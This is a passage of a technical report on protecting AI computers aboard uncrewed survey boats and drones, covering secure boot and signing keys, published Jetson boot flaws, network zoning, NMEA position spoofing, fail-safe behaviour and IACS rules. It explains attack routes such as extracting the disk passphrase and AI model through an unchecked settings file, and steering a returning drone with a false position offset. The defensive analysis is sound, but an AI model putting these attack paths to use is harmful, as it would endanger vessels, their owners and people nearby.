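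For an owner who changes models only twice a year, it is simpler to keep the model on the system disk. dm-verity then checks it without any new code, but each new model needs a new root digest, a new signature and a restart. I would choose this for the survey boat because its Jetson already needs restarts for other updates, and a home-made signature check would add another program that could contain a mistake.

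Neither arrangement detects a model that was poisoned before signing. An intruder with full control of the running Jetson could also bypass the model check in memory, but restarting from the verified disk would restore the check.

### Lost keys and locked boats

In *Any possibility ro recover bricked Orin Nano*, the forum user ozgehanozen locked a developer kit and then lost the keys when a drive failed. The person who replied said the board could not be recovered without the keys and suggested NVIDIA's returns process. A boat at sea would keep running if its builder lost the keys, because its software already has valid signatures, but the builder could no longer sign a fix for its early boot software.

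Orin allows for this by storing the fingerprints of three keys, and it accepts software signed with any of them that the builder has not revoked. The builder has to burn all three fingerprints into the chip during manufacture. If a thief copies the first or second key, the builder can permanently revoke it. Nobody can revoke the third, so a thief who copied it could sign boot software for those boats for as long as they are in service. The builder should keep the third key in offline storage and use it only after revoking the other two. Thor accepts 16 keys, of which the builder can revoke 15.

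Repairs abroad take more planning. If salt water destroys the Jetson while the boat is in a foreign port, the technician can't move the old drive to a new module, because the drive's passphrase depends on the old chip's number. Copying another boat's disk may not work either. A user in *Recommended Procedure to Create a Golden Image with Secure Boot* reports that, after enabling secure boot and encryption on one Orin, it no longer seemed possible to back up the device and install its image on another.

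A new module from a local dealer would normally have blank fuses and no identity certificate, so it is more practical to prepare locked spares at home. NVIDIA's tools can sign software and install it in separate steps, so the technician can install files that the builder signed earlier, without needing the signing key on site. Survey data on the old drive is lost unless it has already been sent ashore or the owner stored a second passphrase. The Linux disk format allows several passphrases, but each is another secret that somebody could steal.

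Some owners never had the key. In *TX1 module locked*, vsw tried to install software on an older Jetson, but the tools required a key. Someone replied that secure boot had been enabled, that nobody could reverse the fuses, and that these modules should not ship in that state. An earlier owner or device maker had most likely locked it.

A boat owner whose builder goes out of business would be in much the same position. The boat would still sail, but nobody could sign a new kernel, and known flaws would accumulate. The owner can ask for a contract that places the keys with a third party, though this gives thieves one more place to steal them from. Or the builder could burn the fingerprint of the owner's key into one of Orin's three slots. The owner could then sign boot software for every boat with that fingerprint, so the builder would need a separate set of keys for each customer. The owner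 would also need the UEFI keys and the builder's drivers and source code, because a signing key only lets the owner install a fix that somebody has already written.

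## How well has secure boot held up on real devices?

Attackers with physical access have defeated secure boot on Jetsons, satellite terminals and PCs, and have broken into drones that accept only signed firmware. Remote attackers have defeated secure boot less often, though criminals have sold a tool that does so on Windows PCs. The Jetson flaw that ONEKEY published in September 2026 is the most relevant case for the survey boat.

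### A name that ran as a command

The boat's drive has a small unencrypted partition for the start-up files and a large encrypted one for nearly everything else. When the Jetson first starts, a script in the initial file system encrypts the large partition according to a settings file. One of the file's four values is a name for the unlocked disk. The script inserts this value into a command and runs it, but did not check that the value was only a name, so it would also run any command somebody wrote there.

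In the attack Kaiser describes, the attacker writes a false settings file to the unencrypted partition, then uses the firmware's menu to change a start-up option so that the script reads its settings from there. At the next restart, the script's signature is still valid because nobody has altered it. The script then reads the unsigned settings file and gives the attacker full control of the computer.

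At that stage, the protected program that supplies the disk's passphrase is still running, so the attacker can request the passphrase and open the encrypted partition. ONEKEY confirmed that the attack works on a device whose disk is already encrypted.

On the survey boat, an intruder could copy the camera recordings, the AI model and any stored passwords. They could also replace the AI program, undo the menu change and close the hatch, and the boat would then start normally with valid signatures. Continuous disk checking with dm-verity would catch the replaced program at the next normal start, but the intruder would already have the data.

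NVIDIA received ONEKEY's report on 20 May and confirmed on 17 June that it could reproduce the problem. ONEKEY allows 90 days before it publishes, which gave NVIDIA until 18 August, but it granted another two weeks at NVIDIA's request. ONEKEY published on 3 September, 106 days after its report.

By then NVIDIA had fixed the flaw in every branch except 38. The corrected script no longer runs text it assembled from the file, and it checks the format of each value. Kaiser guessed from the numbering that the next versions in branch 38 would contain the fix. Thor owners could move to branch 39 instead.

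Owners who cannot update yet can set a password on the firmware menu and remove the pause during start-up when someone can open it. The password does not help on a device with the default OemK1 key, because an attacker could replace the stored start-up options directly on the memory chip.

The flaw had no CVE number when ONEKEY published it, so a scanner that looks for catalogued flaws could not have reported it. On 24 November NVIDIA issued a bulletin covering ten flaws in Jetson and IGX, its industrial counterpart, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). The three flaws that the article highlights don't concern start-up, but an owner could check the other seven to see whether ONEKEY's flaw now has a number.

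The most severe flaw in the bulletin, CVE-2026-65135, scores 9.8 out of 10. It is in NVIDIA's video software and could let an attacker run code, which secure boot would not prevent.

### Five flaws in 19 months

NVIDIA had fixed several other Jetson start-up flaws since February 2025.

| Flaw | Access needed | What failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148, February 2025 | Physical; no login | Recovery mode loaded untrusted code | 35.6.1, 36.4.3 |
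| CVE-2025-33182, October 2025 | Administrator rights; no visit | UEFI let an administrator corrupt the hardware description | 35.6.3 |
| CVE-2026-24153, March 2026 | Physical, with a basic login | The program that supplies the disk passphrase stayed on | 35.6.4 |
| CVE-2026-24154, March 2026 | Physical; no login | The initial file system accepted harmful start-up options | 35.6.4, 36.5 |
| ONEKEY's flaw, September 2026 | Physical; no login | A script ran text from an unchecked settings file | 35.6.5, 36.5.2, 39.2.1 |

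The first flaw appears under two numbers. heise's *AI platforms* lists it as CVE-2025-0148, but NVIDIA's record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), gives CVE-2024-0148. Vulners, a catalogue of security notices, also links the 2024 number to NVIDIA's bulletin of 25 February 2025. The 2025 number is probably a slip, as NVIDIA reserved the 2024 number in December 2023 but did not use it until 2025.

Recovery mode lets a technician reinstall the software on an NVIDIA Jetson that no longer starts. NVIDIA filed the flaw in this mode under CWE-447, a category for security features that appear to work but were never implemented. If that category is accurate, device builders were relying on a check that did not exist.

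The CVE-2024-0148 record lists only one Jetson module, the large AGX Orin. In *Impact of cve-2024-0148 on NVidia Orin NX and Orin Nano*, a customer with the smaller modules asked on NVIDIA's forum whether they were affected too, and was told that the whole Orin family was. Small boats and drones are more likely to carry the smaller modules, so some of the owners who most needed the fix could have read the record and concluded that they were safe. The customer also asked for the individual code changes, but was told to install a full new release, which an integrator would then have to test.

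In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin described a recovery-mode flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch and the Jetson TX1. Anyone with access to the USB port could run unsigned code. An update could correct the 2025 flaw because it was in UEFI, but nobody can rewrite a boot ROM, so the Tegra chips already sold stayed vulnerable.

CVE-2025-33182 is the only flaw in the table that an attacker can exploit without visiting the boat. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-33182* (2025) rates it as exploitable over a network by someone who already has high privileges. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists Orin modules with version 35.6.2 or earlier as affected. An intruder who had stolen the survey boat's administrator password could damage the file that tells Linux what hardware is present. The Jetson might then lose access to its camera or fail to start,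 and nobody would be aboard to fix it.

Attackers may have been able to combine the two flaws from March 2026. One let a person without a login run code by injecting start-up options, according to NVD. The other left the passphrase program on after it should have stopped, so someone who could already run code might obtain the disk's key. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson Linux initrd nvluks TApp Not Disabled Info Disclosure* (2026) rates the second flaw as a serious information leak that does not by itself let anyone change data. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24153* lists version 35.6.4 as the fix for the second flaw, but it is an automated analysis, so owners should confirm the number with NVIDIA.

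Standard severity scores understate the danger of these flaws to a remote platform. NIST's ratings for CVE-2026-24154 work out to a score of 6.8 out of 10, but it would be 9.8 if an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network and nothing else changed. Lowering the score because the attacker needs physical access makes much less sense for a boat that a stranger can tow away than for a server in a locked room.

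Commercial drones use these modules too. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, uses the Jetson Orin Nano Super in its fleet. Whether Wing's drones were vulnerable would depend on their software release and on how Wing configured them.

### Bugs, leaked keys, faults and defaults

ONEKEY's flaw is a bug in signed code, and PC firmware has the same problem. Some firmware includes UEFI Shell, a diagnostic program that can change the computer's memory before the operating system starts, and relies on removing it from the start-up menu to block it when Secure Boot is on. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) reports that some products from AMI, Insyde and Cisco did not reliably remove duplicate menu entries, so an attacker with local or physical access could add one and start the shell. An ordinary industrial PC on a ship may well run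 firmware from one of these companies.

Attackers can still exploit a bug like this after it has been fixed. In March 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, a tool sold on criminal forums that got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw more than a year earlier, but PCs still accepted the old boot loader because its signature remained valid, so BlackLotus brought its own copy. The attacker needed administrator rights but not physical access.

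An attacker with a leaked key can defeat secure boot without exploiting a bug. AMI supplied PC makers with a sample platform key, the key at the top of the UEFI hierarchy, in a certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST". The makers were supposed to replace it, but many shipped it. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that the private half of the key had been on GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone who had it could authorize malicious start-up software on hundreds of models from companies including Dell, HP and Lenovo. Binarly called the problem PKfail.

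A Jetson builder creates its own platform key, so AMI's key does not endanger the survey boat, but the builder can still be careless with its own. NVIDIA's *Enable Secure Boot for UEFI*, a guide for IGX, shows how to make example keys on an ordinary computer and says they are for demonstration only. A builder who ships boats with keys made this way may have the private keys on an engineer's laptop.

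Revoking a stolen boot key requires visiting or updating every device, because the procedure in NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* includes reinstalling the boot software. Until this is done on a boat's device, that device will still accept software signed with the stolen key.

Fault attacks cause errors in the chip itself. In August 2022 Lennert Wouters, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, demonstrated one on the Starlink user terminal, the dish that connects a ship or house to SpaceX's satellites. He attached a small circuit that briefly cut the processor's supply voltage during the boot ROM's signature check. When the timing was right, the processor made an error and accepted altered software. The parts cost about $25, but finding the right timing took expertise and a lot of patience.

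SpaceX could make the attack harder with an update but could not repair the boot ROM in terminals it had already sold. The damage was limited because an attacker had to open and modify each terminal separately. Wouters's result applies to the hardware of that time, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the method against a ship.

The last and most ordinary cause is a permissive setting. In January 2023 Dawid Potocki, a student, reported that more than 290 models of MSI motherboard had Secure Boot settings that let any software start, signed or not, even though the menu showed Secure Boot as on. MSI replied that it had chosen the setting for users' convenience and would change it.

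On edge devices, the builder has to do more than correct a menu setting. For IGX, NVIDIA's *Enable Secure Boot for Pre-UEFI Phases* requires the builder to request special keys from an NVIDIA representative before burning any fuses. A small company with a delivery date has good reason to put this off, since secure boot doesn't affect how well a boat sails.

### Drones and what analysts got out of them

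DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, signs and encrypts its firmware, but an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the signed software does not need to replace it. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) found 16 flaws in DJI's drones and gained full control of two models and a remote control. Somebody with access to the operator's phone could trigger 14 of the flaws, and the researchers could crash a drone in mid-flight.

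In the same year, Gabriel Gonzalez of the security company IOActive attacked the update check on a DJI Mavic Pro by disturbing the processor with electromagnetic pulses while it handled an update. The pulses corrupted the processor's memory in a way that could let an attacker run code. The drone was opened up on a workbench, so the result is good evidence of what a laboratory can do with a captured drone but very weak evidence about drones in flight.

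Investigators have also recovered data without defeating the start-up checks. In *DROP (DRone Open source Parser) your drone*, Clark, Meffert and colleagues (2017) extracted flight records from the internal storage of a DJI Phantom III. The files were encrypted, but they worked out the format and wrote a program that lets anyone read positions and flight times. A passphrase that depends on a secret in each chip, like the Jetson's, should make such recovery harder, unless there is a flaw like the one ONEKEY reported.

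Less public detail is available about captured military devices. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast video that Iran said came from the American RQ-170 drone it had displayed two years earlier. If the video was genuine, someone had read at least part of the drone's storage, but the video does not show what protection, if any, the storage had. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U contained a Jetson Orin module on a Chinese board. The module can be identified by physical inspection alone. It would be far more informative to know whether the drone's builder had enabled secure boot and whether Ukraine got past it, but armies on both sides have good reason to keep those details secret.

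### When Microsoft's certificates expired

Most PCs trust start-up software because Microsoft has signed it, directly or through certificates that date from 2011. Two of these expired in late June 2026 and a third in October. PCs kept working because UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, but Microsoft warned of problems with later updates. A computer without the 2023 replacement certificates cannot accept new lists of forbidden software or start-up software signed only with the new keys, so it would remain vulnerable to future attacks like BlackLotus.

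The survey boat's Jetson is mostly unaffected because its builder signs the kernel. An IGX device could be affected if its builder had followed NVIDIA's guide, which adds two of Microsoft's 2011 certificates to the builder's own. If the integrator later switched to a Linux loader that Microsoft had signed only with a 2023 key, the device would reject the loader and the update would fail, even though nothing was wrong with the software. The builder can prevent this by first adding the certificate for that key, in an update signed with the builder's own key.

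A boat that starts only its builder's software probably needs neither of Microsoft's certificates. Leaving them out also prevents an old, flawed loader with Microsoft's signature from starting on the boat.

Ships' PCs are a bigger worry. A chart display that still runs Windows 7 will not get the new certificates through Windows Update, and a newer one may miss them if it has no internet connection. Their owners may see no sign of this for years.

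### What intruders had to give up

The clearest evidence that secure boot works comes from phones. In June 2023 the security company Kaspersky described Operation Triangulation, a campaign that infected iPhones through messages the owner did not have to open. The attackers had several previously unknown flaws, yet their spyware did not survive a restart. Kaspersky thought limits in the operating system were the most likely reason, and found signs that the attackers had reinfected some phones after a restart.

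An attacker who has to reinfect a device after each restart risks discovery every time, and fails if the owner has installed a fix in the meantime. iPhones create this obstacle by verifying the whole operating system, but on a Jetson whose main disk is unchecked, an intruder can add a program that runs at every startup. For the same protection, the survey boat's builder would have to add dm-verity to check the disk, and the pilot would have to restart the computer occasionally. Weekly restarts would reduce the longest time an intruder could remain, if present only in memory, from 42 days to seven. The owner would still have to fix the original vulnerability, because the intruder could use it again.

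On a Jetson with all its checks enabled, four of the five flaws in the table require someone to be at the device. This gives a fleet considerable protection, because an intruder who takes over 20 boats through a shared password would still have to visit each one to plant a false kernel using those four flaws. A stolen signing key or a remotely exploitable flaw in the start-up software would remove this protection.

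Secure boot and disk encryption also make a boat harder to copy. But ONEKEY's attack unlocks the disk on its original chip, so a thief with an unpatched boat could still copy the AI model and run it elsewhere. Public evidence of thieves' failed attempts to clone such a device is lacking, as one would expect.

### Counting the locks

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of secure-boot use on ships' AI computers, drones or edge devices in general. The usual method, analysing firmware files, cannot supply one. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, examined more than 10,000 firmware files and found that embedded devices largely lacked the standard protections against memory errors. Those protections can be seen in a firmware file, but secure boot is turned on by fuses in the chip, so two boats with identical software can differ in whether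 the hardware checks that software before running it. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to read the fuses on a sample of real devices.

Data on PKfail give a partial measure for PCs and similar machines. By September 2024, people had submitted 10,095 firmware files to Binarly's free scanner, and 791 (about 8%) contained a key that was never meant for products. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to submit a file, so the true share may be lower. The figure also counts only bad keys, so it misses any machines that have a good key but have Secure Boot switched off.

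The published record makes secure boot look worse than it is, because researchers announce successful bypasses, while a thief who fails to get past secure boot on a boat's device tells nobody, and the owner may never learn of the attempt. The record also partly reflects where people were looking. The two March flaws led ONEKEY to its own discovery, which added to the cluster of flaws in 2026. A rival module may have no published flaws simply because no one has examined it.

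There is also an opposite bias, because successful attacks can go unreported. Few people are around to witness tampering with an uncrewed boat, and a navy that can read captured drones will not publish the method. Exploitation statistics are of little help. According to GCVE, EPSS, a model that learns from reported attacks, estimated in September 2026 that the recovery-mode flaw had a 0.29% chance of being exploited within 30 days. Those reports come largely from network sensors, which would not detect someone physically opening a boat to tamper with it.

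Giving testers a set amount of time to break into a fixed sample of devices would be more informative than counting CVEs. A fleet owner could hand over one boat in port, configured exactly like the others, and ask an outside team to copy its data and install a program that survives a restart. If the team succeeds in a day, the owner can fix the weakness and repeat the test.

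## What limits the damage once a device is compromised?

An intruder who controls the survey boat's Jetson still needs a way to control the rudder from it. The damage depends on which other devices the Jetson can reach, which commands those devices accept from it, and what the boat does when something seems wrong.

### One network or five

On a flat network, every device can send messages to every other device. Suppose the Jetson, autopilot, radar, GNSS receiver, thruster controller and satellite terminal all share one switch. An intruder who controls the Jetson can send steering commands to the autopilot, or bypass it and command the thrusters directly. They can also imitate the GNSS receiver, try stolen passwords on the satellite terminal, and discard the pilot's override if it passes through the Jetson. iTrust warns that a compromise of one system on an autonomous ship can cascade through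 the others.

IACS's *UR E26* (2022), from the association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, describes a divided network. The designer groups equipment into security zones, and only explicitly allowed traffic can cross from one to another. Navigation equipment does not share a zone with machinery, and safety functions have a physically separate zone. The survey boat could have five:

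- communications, with the satellite terminal;
- AI, with the Jetson, the camera and the survey data;
- navigation, with the autopilot, GNSS receiver, radar, AIS and compass;
- propulsion, with the thruster controller;
- safety, with a small computer that can cut power to the thrusters.

The intruder on the Jetson can now send only images and data to shore and course requests to the autopilot. The pilot's override goes from the satellite terminal to the autopilot without passing through the Jetson. The intruder can still hide a vessel from the pilot or request a bad course.

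| Measure | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Direct commands from the Jetson to the thrusters | Bad requests over the permitted connection |
| One-way gateway | Messages from the Jetson to the sensors | False data coming from the sensors |
| Narrow command interface | Extreme speeds and turns | A collision within the limits |
| Independent safety controller | A long departure from the planned area | Damage before it reacts; needless stops |
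| Separate maintenance accounts | Use of the Jetson's password on other devices | Misuse of the Jetson itself |

The Jetson needs data from the radar and GNSS receiver but doesn't need to send them anything. A one-way gateway uses hardware to let data flow only to the Jetson, for example with a light source on the sensors' side and only a light detector on the Jetson's side. No software flaw can make the detector transmit. The gateway also prevents the Jetson from requesting a lost message again, but this hardly matters for a position that arrives every second.

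### Who sent this position?

Many boats connect their instruments with one of two standards from the National Marine Electronics Association (NMEA), and neither proves which device sent a message. In the older standard, NMEA 0183, each circuit has one sending device, called the talker, and several listeners, according to *NMEA 2000 Vulnerability to Cyberattacks and Mitigation* (2024). *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) explains that a message can carry a two-letter code for the talker and ends with a checksum. But the code is only text, and anyone can calculate the checksum.

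The wiring gives some protection, because a Jetson connected only as a listener cannot send anything on that circuit. An installer who merges several circuits into one stream removes this protection. The autopilot can then identify the source of a position only by the two-letter code.

NMEA 2000 connects all the devices to one shared cable using the CAN bus, a design from cars. Any device on the bus can transmit when it is ready, according to Kessler's *The CAN Bus in the Maritime Environment Technical Overview and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. An intruder on a connected Jetson could therefore broadcast a position while posing as the GNSS receiver. The real receiver would still be transmitting, but *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) describes how attackers on a car's network can also force a genuine device off the bus.

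A false position sent to the autopilot has the same effect as GNSS spoofing, but the attacker needs no radio transmitter. Galileo's authentication and extra antennas would not help, because the false position never passes through the receiver. The intruder could also suppress warnings. Cyberboat's *Attack Surface of Ships*, a short project page, gives the example of disabled engine alarms.

A gateway between the Jetson and the rest of the boat can stop this impersonation because it can identify the socket each message came through. It can pass only course requests from the Jetson's socket, dropping any GNSS position or engine reading. It can also limit the number of messages per second so that the Jetson cannot flood the cable. It cannot check whether a permitted request is sensible, and it cannot control messages between two devices on the same side of it. If a transmitter outside the boat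 sends the GNSS receiver false signals, the gateway will pass on the resulting false position because it arrives through the right socket.

### Limits on speed and rudder

The autopilot can restrict the Jetson to sending two numbers, a course and a speed. For example, it might accept only speeds up to 3 metres per second and courses within 30 degrees of the planned line. Separate hardware must enforce these limits, because an intruder could remove them from the Jetson. The autopilot must also measure the course limit from the planned line. If it instead allowed changes of up to 10 degrees from the current course, an intruder could turn the boat around with 18 permitted commands.

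At full speed and 30 degrees off course, the boat moves away from its line at:

3 × sin 30° = 1.5 metres per second

The boat leaves a corridor that extends 500 metres to each side after about five and a half minutes. It would reach a rock 150 metres from the line in 100 seconds, while still inside the corridor, so these limits would not prevent that collision. Lowering the maximum speed gives the pilot more time, and halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

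Tight limits can also cause an accident, because a Jetson that is working properly may need to turn the vessel 60 degrees to avoid a ferry. The designer could allow a larger turn for a minute when the radar, which the intruder does not control, shows an echo ahead.

An independent safety controller is a simple computer that can stop the thrusters whatever commands the Jetson and autopilot send. It could do this when the boat leaves the corridor, for example. It needs its own position source and power supply, because an intruder may otherwise be able to feed it false positions or switch it off. Many such controllers also monitor a regular status signal from the main computer. This detects a crash but can miss an intruder, who can keep the signal going.

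Attackers can also target automatic protection. In *Cybersecurity risk assessment of a marine Dual-Fuel engine on inland waterways ship*, Bolbot, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied a laboratory engine and assumed it was connected to a typical ship's network. The engine's control unit monitors values such as oil pressure and cooling-water temperature, and gradually cuts the fuel when one is abnormal. If an attacker could falsify a temperature reading, the unit might shut down a healthy engine. In a narrow river, losing propulsion could be more dangerous than overheating.

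The same unit also controls fuel injection and engine speed, so an intruder who took it over could both misuse the engine and disable its protection. This is the argument for a separate safety controller with sensors wired directly to it.

### The maintenance account

Technicians need more access than the Jetson does, so a narrow command interface is little use if their password is stored on the Jetson. Each device should have its own maintenance account, which the owner should keep active only while somebody needs it. IACS also requires a second proof of identity for people logging in from outside, a log of every session, and automatic logout if the connection fails.

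These measures address the leaked passwords that came up in the tanker investigations. They do not protect a password that a technician types into an already compromised Jetson, but with separate accounts, that password would not give an attacker access to the autopilot.

IACS also calls for a responsible person on board to accept each remote session, which is impossible on the survey boat. Instead, the pilot could open a one-hour maintenance window from shore, with a colleague's approval. This would stop someone who had stolen only a technician's login, but not an intruder who controlled the shore centre and could both open the window and approve it.

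### When to stop, and when to go home

Once the pilot suspects an attack, the first step is to cut off the Jetson and let the boat continue without it. IACS requires designers to make it possible to isolate a zone without losing the main functions of the equipment inside. The American Bureau of Shipping's summary *Maritime Cybersecurity* lists two further responses: local or manual operation, and fallback to a "minimal risk condition", the safest state the vessel can reach with whatever still works.

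| Platform | Usual fallback | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship | Manual steering, visual navigation, anchoring | Enough people with recent practice | Fog, darkness or deep water |
| Uncrewed boat | Stop, hold position or return to port | Open water; a true position for the last two | Drifts ashore or into traffic |
| Drone | Hover, land or return home | Battery; usually a true position | Lands on people or near the attacker |
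| Fixed station | Keep recording without the AI | Storage and power | Nobody receives a warning |

*Vessels Cybersecurity* (2020) notes that a crewed ship without satellite navigation or communications relies, as a last resort, on its crew and older equipment such as paper charts. The crew can judge whether the ship is safer stopped or moving, but on an uncrewed platform the designer has to make that choice in advance.

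Returning home is a common choice for drones that lose their radio link, but it can take a drone to the wrong place. If an attacker has falsified its position:

believed position = true position + offset

The drone stops when its believed position matches home, so its true position is then:

true position = home − offset

If a drone's position is falsified by two kilometres to the east while it is returning home, it will land two kilometres west of home. An attacker can trigger the return by jamming the control link and choose the landing place by setting the offset. If the drone's AI computer can change the stored home point, an intruder on that computer may not need a transmitter.

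Holding position can fail in the same way. A stopped survey boat may use GNSS and its thrusters to avoid drifting with the current. If a false GNSS position shifted slowly, the thrusters would move the boat away while the pilot's chart showed it standing still.

The fallback should therefore depend on the fault. If the boat has lost its link but its GNSS position agrees with the radar picture of the coast, it can go home. If its position is in doubt, it is safer to head slowly away from land by compass, check the depth, and then stop. A compass error of 5 degrees would put the boat about 870 metres off course after 10 kilometres, which is tolerable in open water but not in a harbour entrance.

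### What 20 military mariners said they would do

*Batten the Hatches* (Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how crews might respond to an attack. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the Georgia Tech researchers interviewed 20 people who had served or worked on US Navy and Coast Guard vessels, for about an hour each. Fifteen were from the Coast Guard, and 16 had been in charge of a ship's watch. The researchers recruited half of the 20 participants through their own professional contacts.

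Seventeen had taken the same annual online course in cybersecurity, and 13 thought it largely irrelevant to their work aboard. Eighteen said their training did not distinguish office computers from operational technology (OT) such as propulsion. Thirteen described training for physical threats, such as fire and flooding, as thorough and taken seriously. The online course may still have done some good. One officer said people used to plug phones into Coast Guard computers every reserve weekend, but reported not having seen this for seven or eight years.

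Sixteen participants then discussed three hypothetical failures: a false GPS position in clear weather, a loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and an electronic chart failure in a congested channel at night. All but one said they would first make the ship safe, often by slowing down or heading for open water. Twelve would switch to backups, ten would get the anchor ready and nine would warn nearby ships.

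The participants looked for a cause only afterwards. Fifteen would check for physical damage and ten would restart the equipment. Restarting may remove an intruder but can also destroy evidence. One officer said, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first." The participants knew the interview was about cybersecurity, so an officer on watch might take even longer to suspect an attack.

Von Brock and colleagues argue that dealing with the ship's safety before investigating the computers protects the ship but can leave an attacker in control for longer. The order is sound, because avoiding a grounding is more urgent than reading computer logs. The crew could still add one quick step, such as disconnecting a suspect system, if someone had already confirmed that the ship could run without it.

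False data is the harder problem because it may not trigger the response. Eighteen of the 20 expected to recognise an attack by an obvious failure, and only six emphasised checking one sensor against another. In *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (gHale, 2026), Raymaker gives the example of a ship whose false position stays close to the true one until it is too late to turn.

### How far this applies to merchant crews

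Merchant officers would probably take the same first steps, because they learn much the same seamanship. They probably have the same training gap too. *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), an earlier interview study of mostly civilian mariners by much the same team, found that they often did not connect a cyberattack with physical consequences. They also did not mention attacks on propulsion or false data as consequences, although differences in the questions asked may explain part of the contrast between the two studies.

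The later steps are harder for a merchant ship to copy because it has fewer people to call. Ten of the 16 military mariners would call more people to help, and a military crew can turn to a dedicated response team. Bolbot and colleagues assume that the captain of their inland vessel is alone aboard, which they describe as typical of such vessels. Nobody put the three scenarios to civilian crews, so there is no direct comparison.

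The interviews also record what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure.

### Three minutes or nine

Santos Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, put Portuguese Navy piloting teams in a ship simulator and shifted their GNSS position 600 metres west. In the main experiment, all but one of the teams noticed within three minutes. The remaining team kept reporting the false position and took nine minutes to notice. In earlier trials of the method, one of three teams never noticed.

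The teams reported their positions about every three minutes, and most caught the error before they could report it twice. At 3 metres per second, the survey boat would travel 540 metres in three minutes and 1.6 kilometres in nine. A cargo ship at 15 knots would travel about 1.4 and 4.2 kilometres over the same times.

These times are probably optimistic for a real attack at sea. The false position jumped, whereas a careful attacker would make it drift, and the teams had landmarks to compare it with. But some teams lacked key members, and the simulator's view differed from a real one, both of which could have slowed them down. The experiment also did not test an intruder on an AI computer, who might hide a vessel instead of falsifying a position.

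Recovery times are harder to find. One participant in the Georgia Tech study, who had worked with response teams, said that somebody would be on the next flight to the ship. For the survey boat, the journey home may take up most of the recovery time. At a cautious 1.5 metres per second, the boat would need nearly eight days to reach a port 1,000 kilometres away. If it has a recovery system that the intruder could not alter, the pilot may be able to restore the Jetson while the boat is still at sea, but must also block the route the intruder used.

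The tests IACS describes include flooding the network from inside and checking that only documented traffic crosses between zones. They show whether a barrier works, but not how quickly a person notices that something has got past it. A boat owner could measure that near the coast, with a technician aboard ready to take over. A tester would make the Jetson request bad courses and hide a vessel, then record how long it takes the pilot to notice, the boat to reach a safe state and the technician to restore clean software. The pilot on duty should not know the date of the test.

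## What do the rules require, and do they reach AI devices?

Most rules treat an AI device like any other computer. They may require its maker to supply patches or the ship's owner to list it in an inventory, but no binding maritime rule requires anyone to test whether an attacker can deceive its model. The binding rules don't cover many of the devices described so far, because they are on ships that are too old or boats that are too small.

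### Ships contracted since July 2024

Classification societies certify ships against technical standards, and a ship without a certificate has trouble finding insurance. Their association, IACS, has two cybersecurity requirements. *Cyber resilience of ships* (UR E26, 2023) covers the ship as a whole, and *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (UR E27, 2023) covers each computer system aboard.

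Both are mandatory for ships with a building contract signed on or after 1 July 2024, mainly passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. They are only guidance for older ships, small cargo vessels, yachts, fishing vessels and warships. IACS limited the scope because smaller and unconventional vessels would have struggled to comply, according to MarineLink's *IACS Enhances Its Cyber Safety Unified Requirements*.

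E27 lists 41 security capabilities. Thirty apply to every system in scope, and the other eleven apply only to systems that communicate with outside networks. IACS intends much of the list to guard against "casual or coincidental" access and manipulation. The list draws on IEC 62443, a family of industrial security standards that uses those words for the lowest of its four levels of protection. A certified ship should withstand a careless contractor or a stray virus, but the state hackers that the Coast Guard and FBI reported on ships' firewalls are much more capable attackers.

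IACS requires suppliers to make security updates available, explain their side effects and let users verify that they are genuine. Before a remote update, the owner needs the supplier's confirmation that it has been tested. But IACS sets no deadline in days, so a ship with a patch gap of 135 days could pass its survey if the records showed that the owner had followed the approved procedure.

**Boot integrity.** E27's list of 41 capabilities does not include secure boot. The list comes from the part of IEC 62443 on whole systems, whereas boot integrity appears in the part on individual components. Suppliers must protect their signing keys only if they sign their software. E26's recovery rules come closer, requiring that a system be able to reload all its software and data from a read-only source. If that source included the AI model, a reload would remove any model an intruder had put in its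 place.

E26 also requires that staff can return to a "previous safe configuration" during remote maintenance. A strict anti-rollback counter could prevent this. The word "safe" may allow the counter to block a release with a known flaw, but a supplier should confirm this with the surveyor before fitting it.

**Sensor data.** A system must check the syntax, length and content of data that reaches it through an untrusted network and directly affects what it does. A false AIS message would pass the syntax check. One could read "content" broadly enough to require a plausibility check, which would catch a sudden jump in position but not a slow drift. False satellite signals arrive through an antenna, which may not count as an untrusted network, so the requirement does not clearly cover them.

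E27 also requires systems to be able to set their outputs to a fixed state when an attack prevents normal operation. The permitted states include no power and the last known value. A rudder held at its last known value could keep the ship circling until somebody intervenes.

### Is an AI lookout in scope?

E26 covers OT whose failure could endanger the ship, including steering and propulsion, as well as legally required navigation systems. A computer that sends course changes to the autopilot is clearly in scope. A camera used only to advise the crew is a harder case, since no law requires it and it controls nothing. Tierney (2024), in *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance*, notes that ordinary IT is not covered directly but may be brought into scope.

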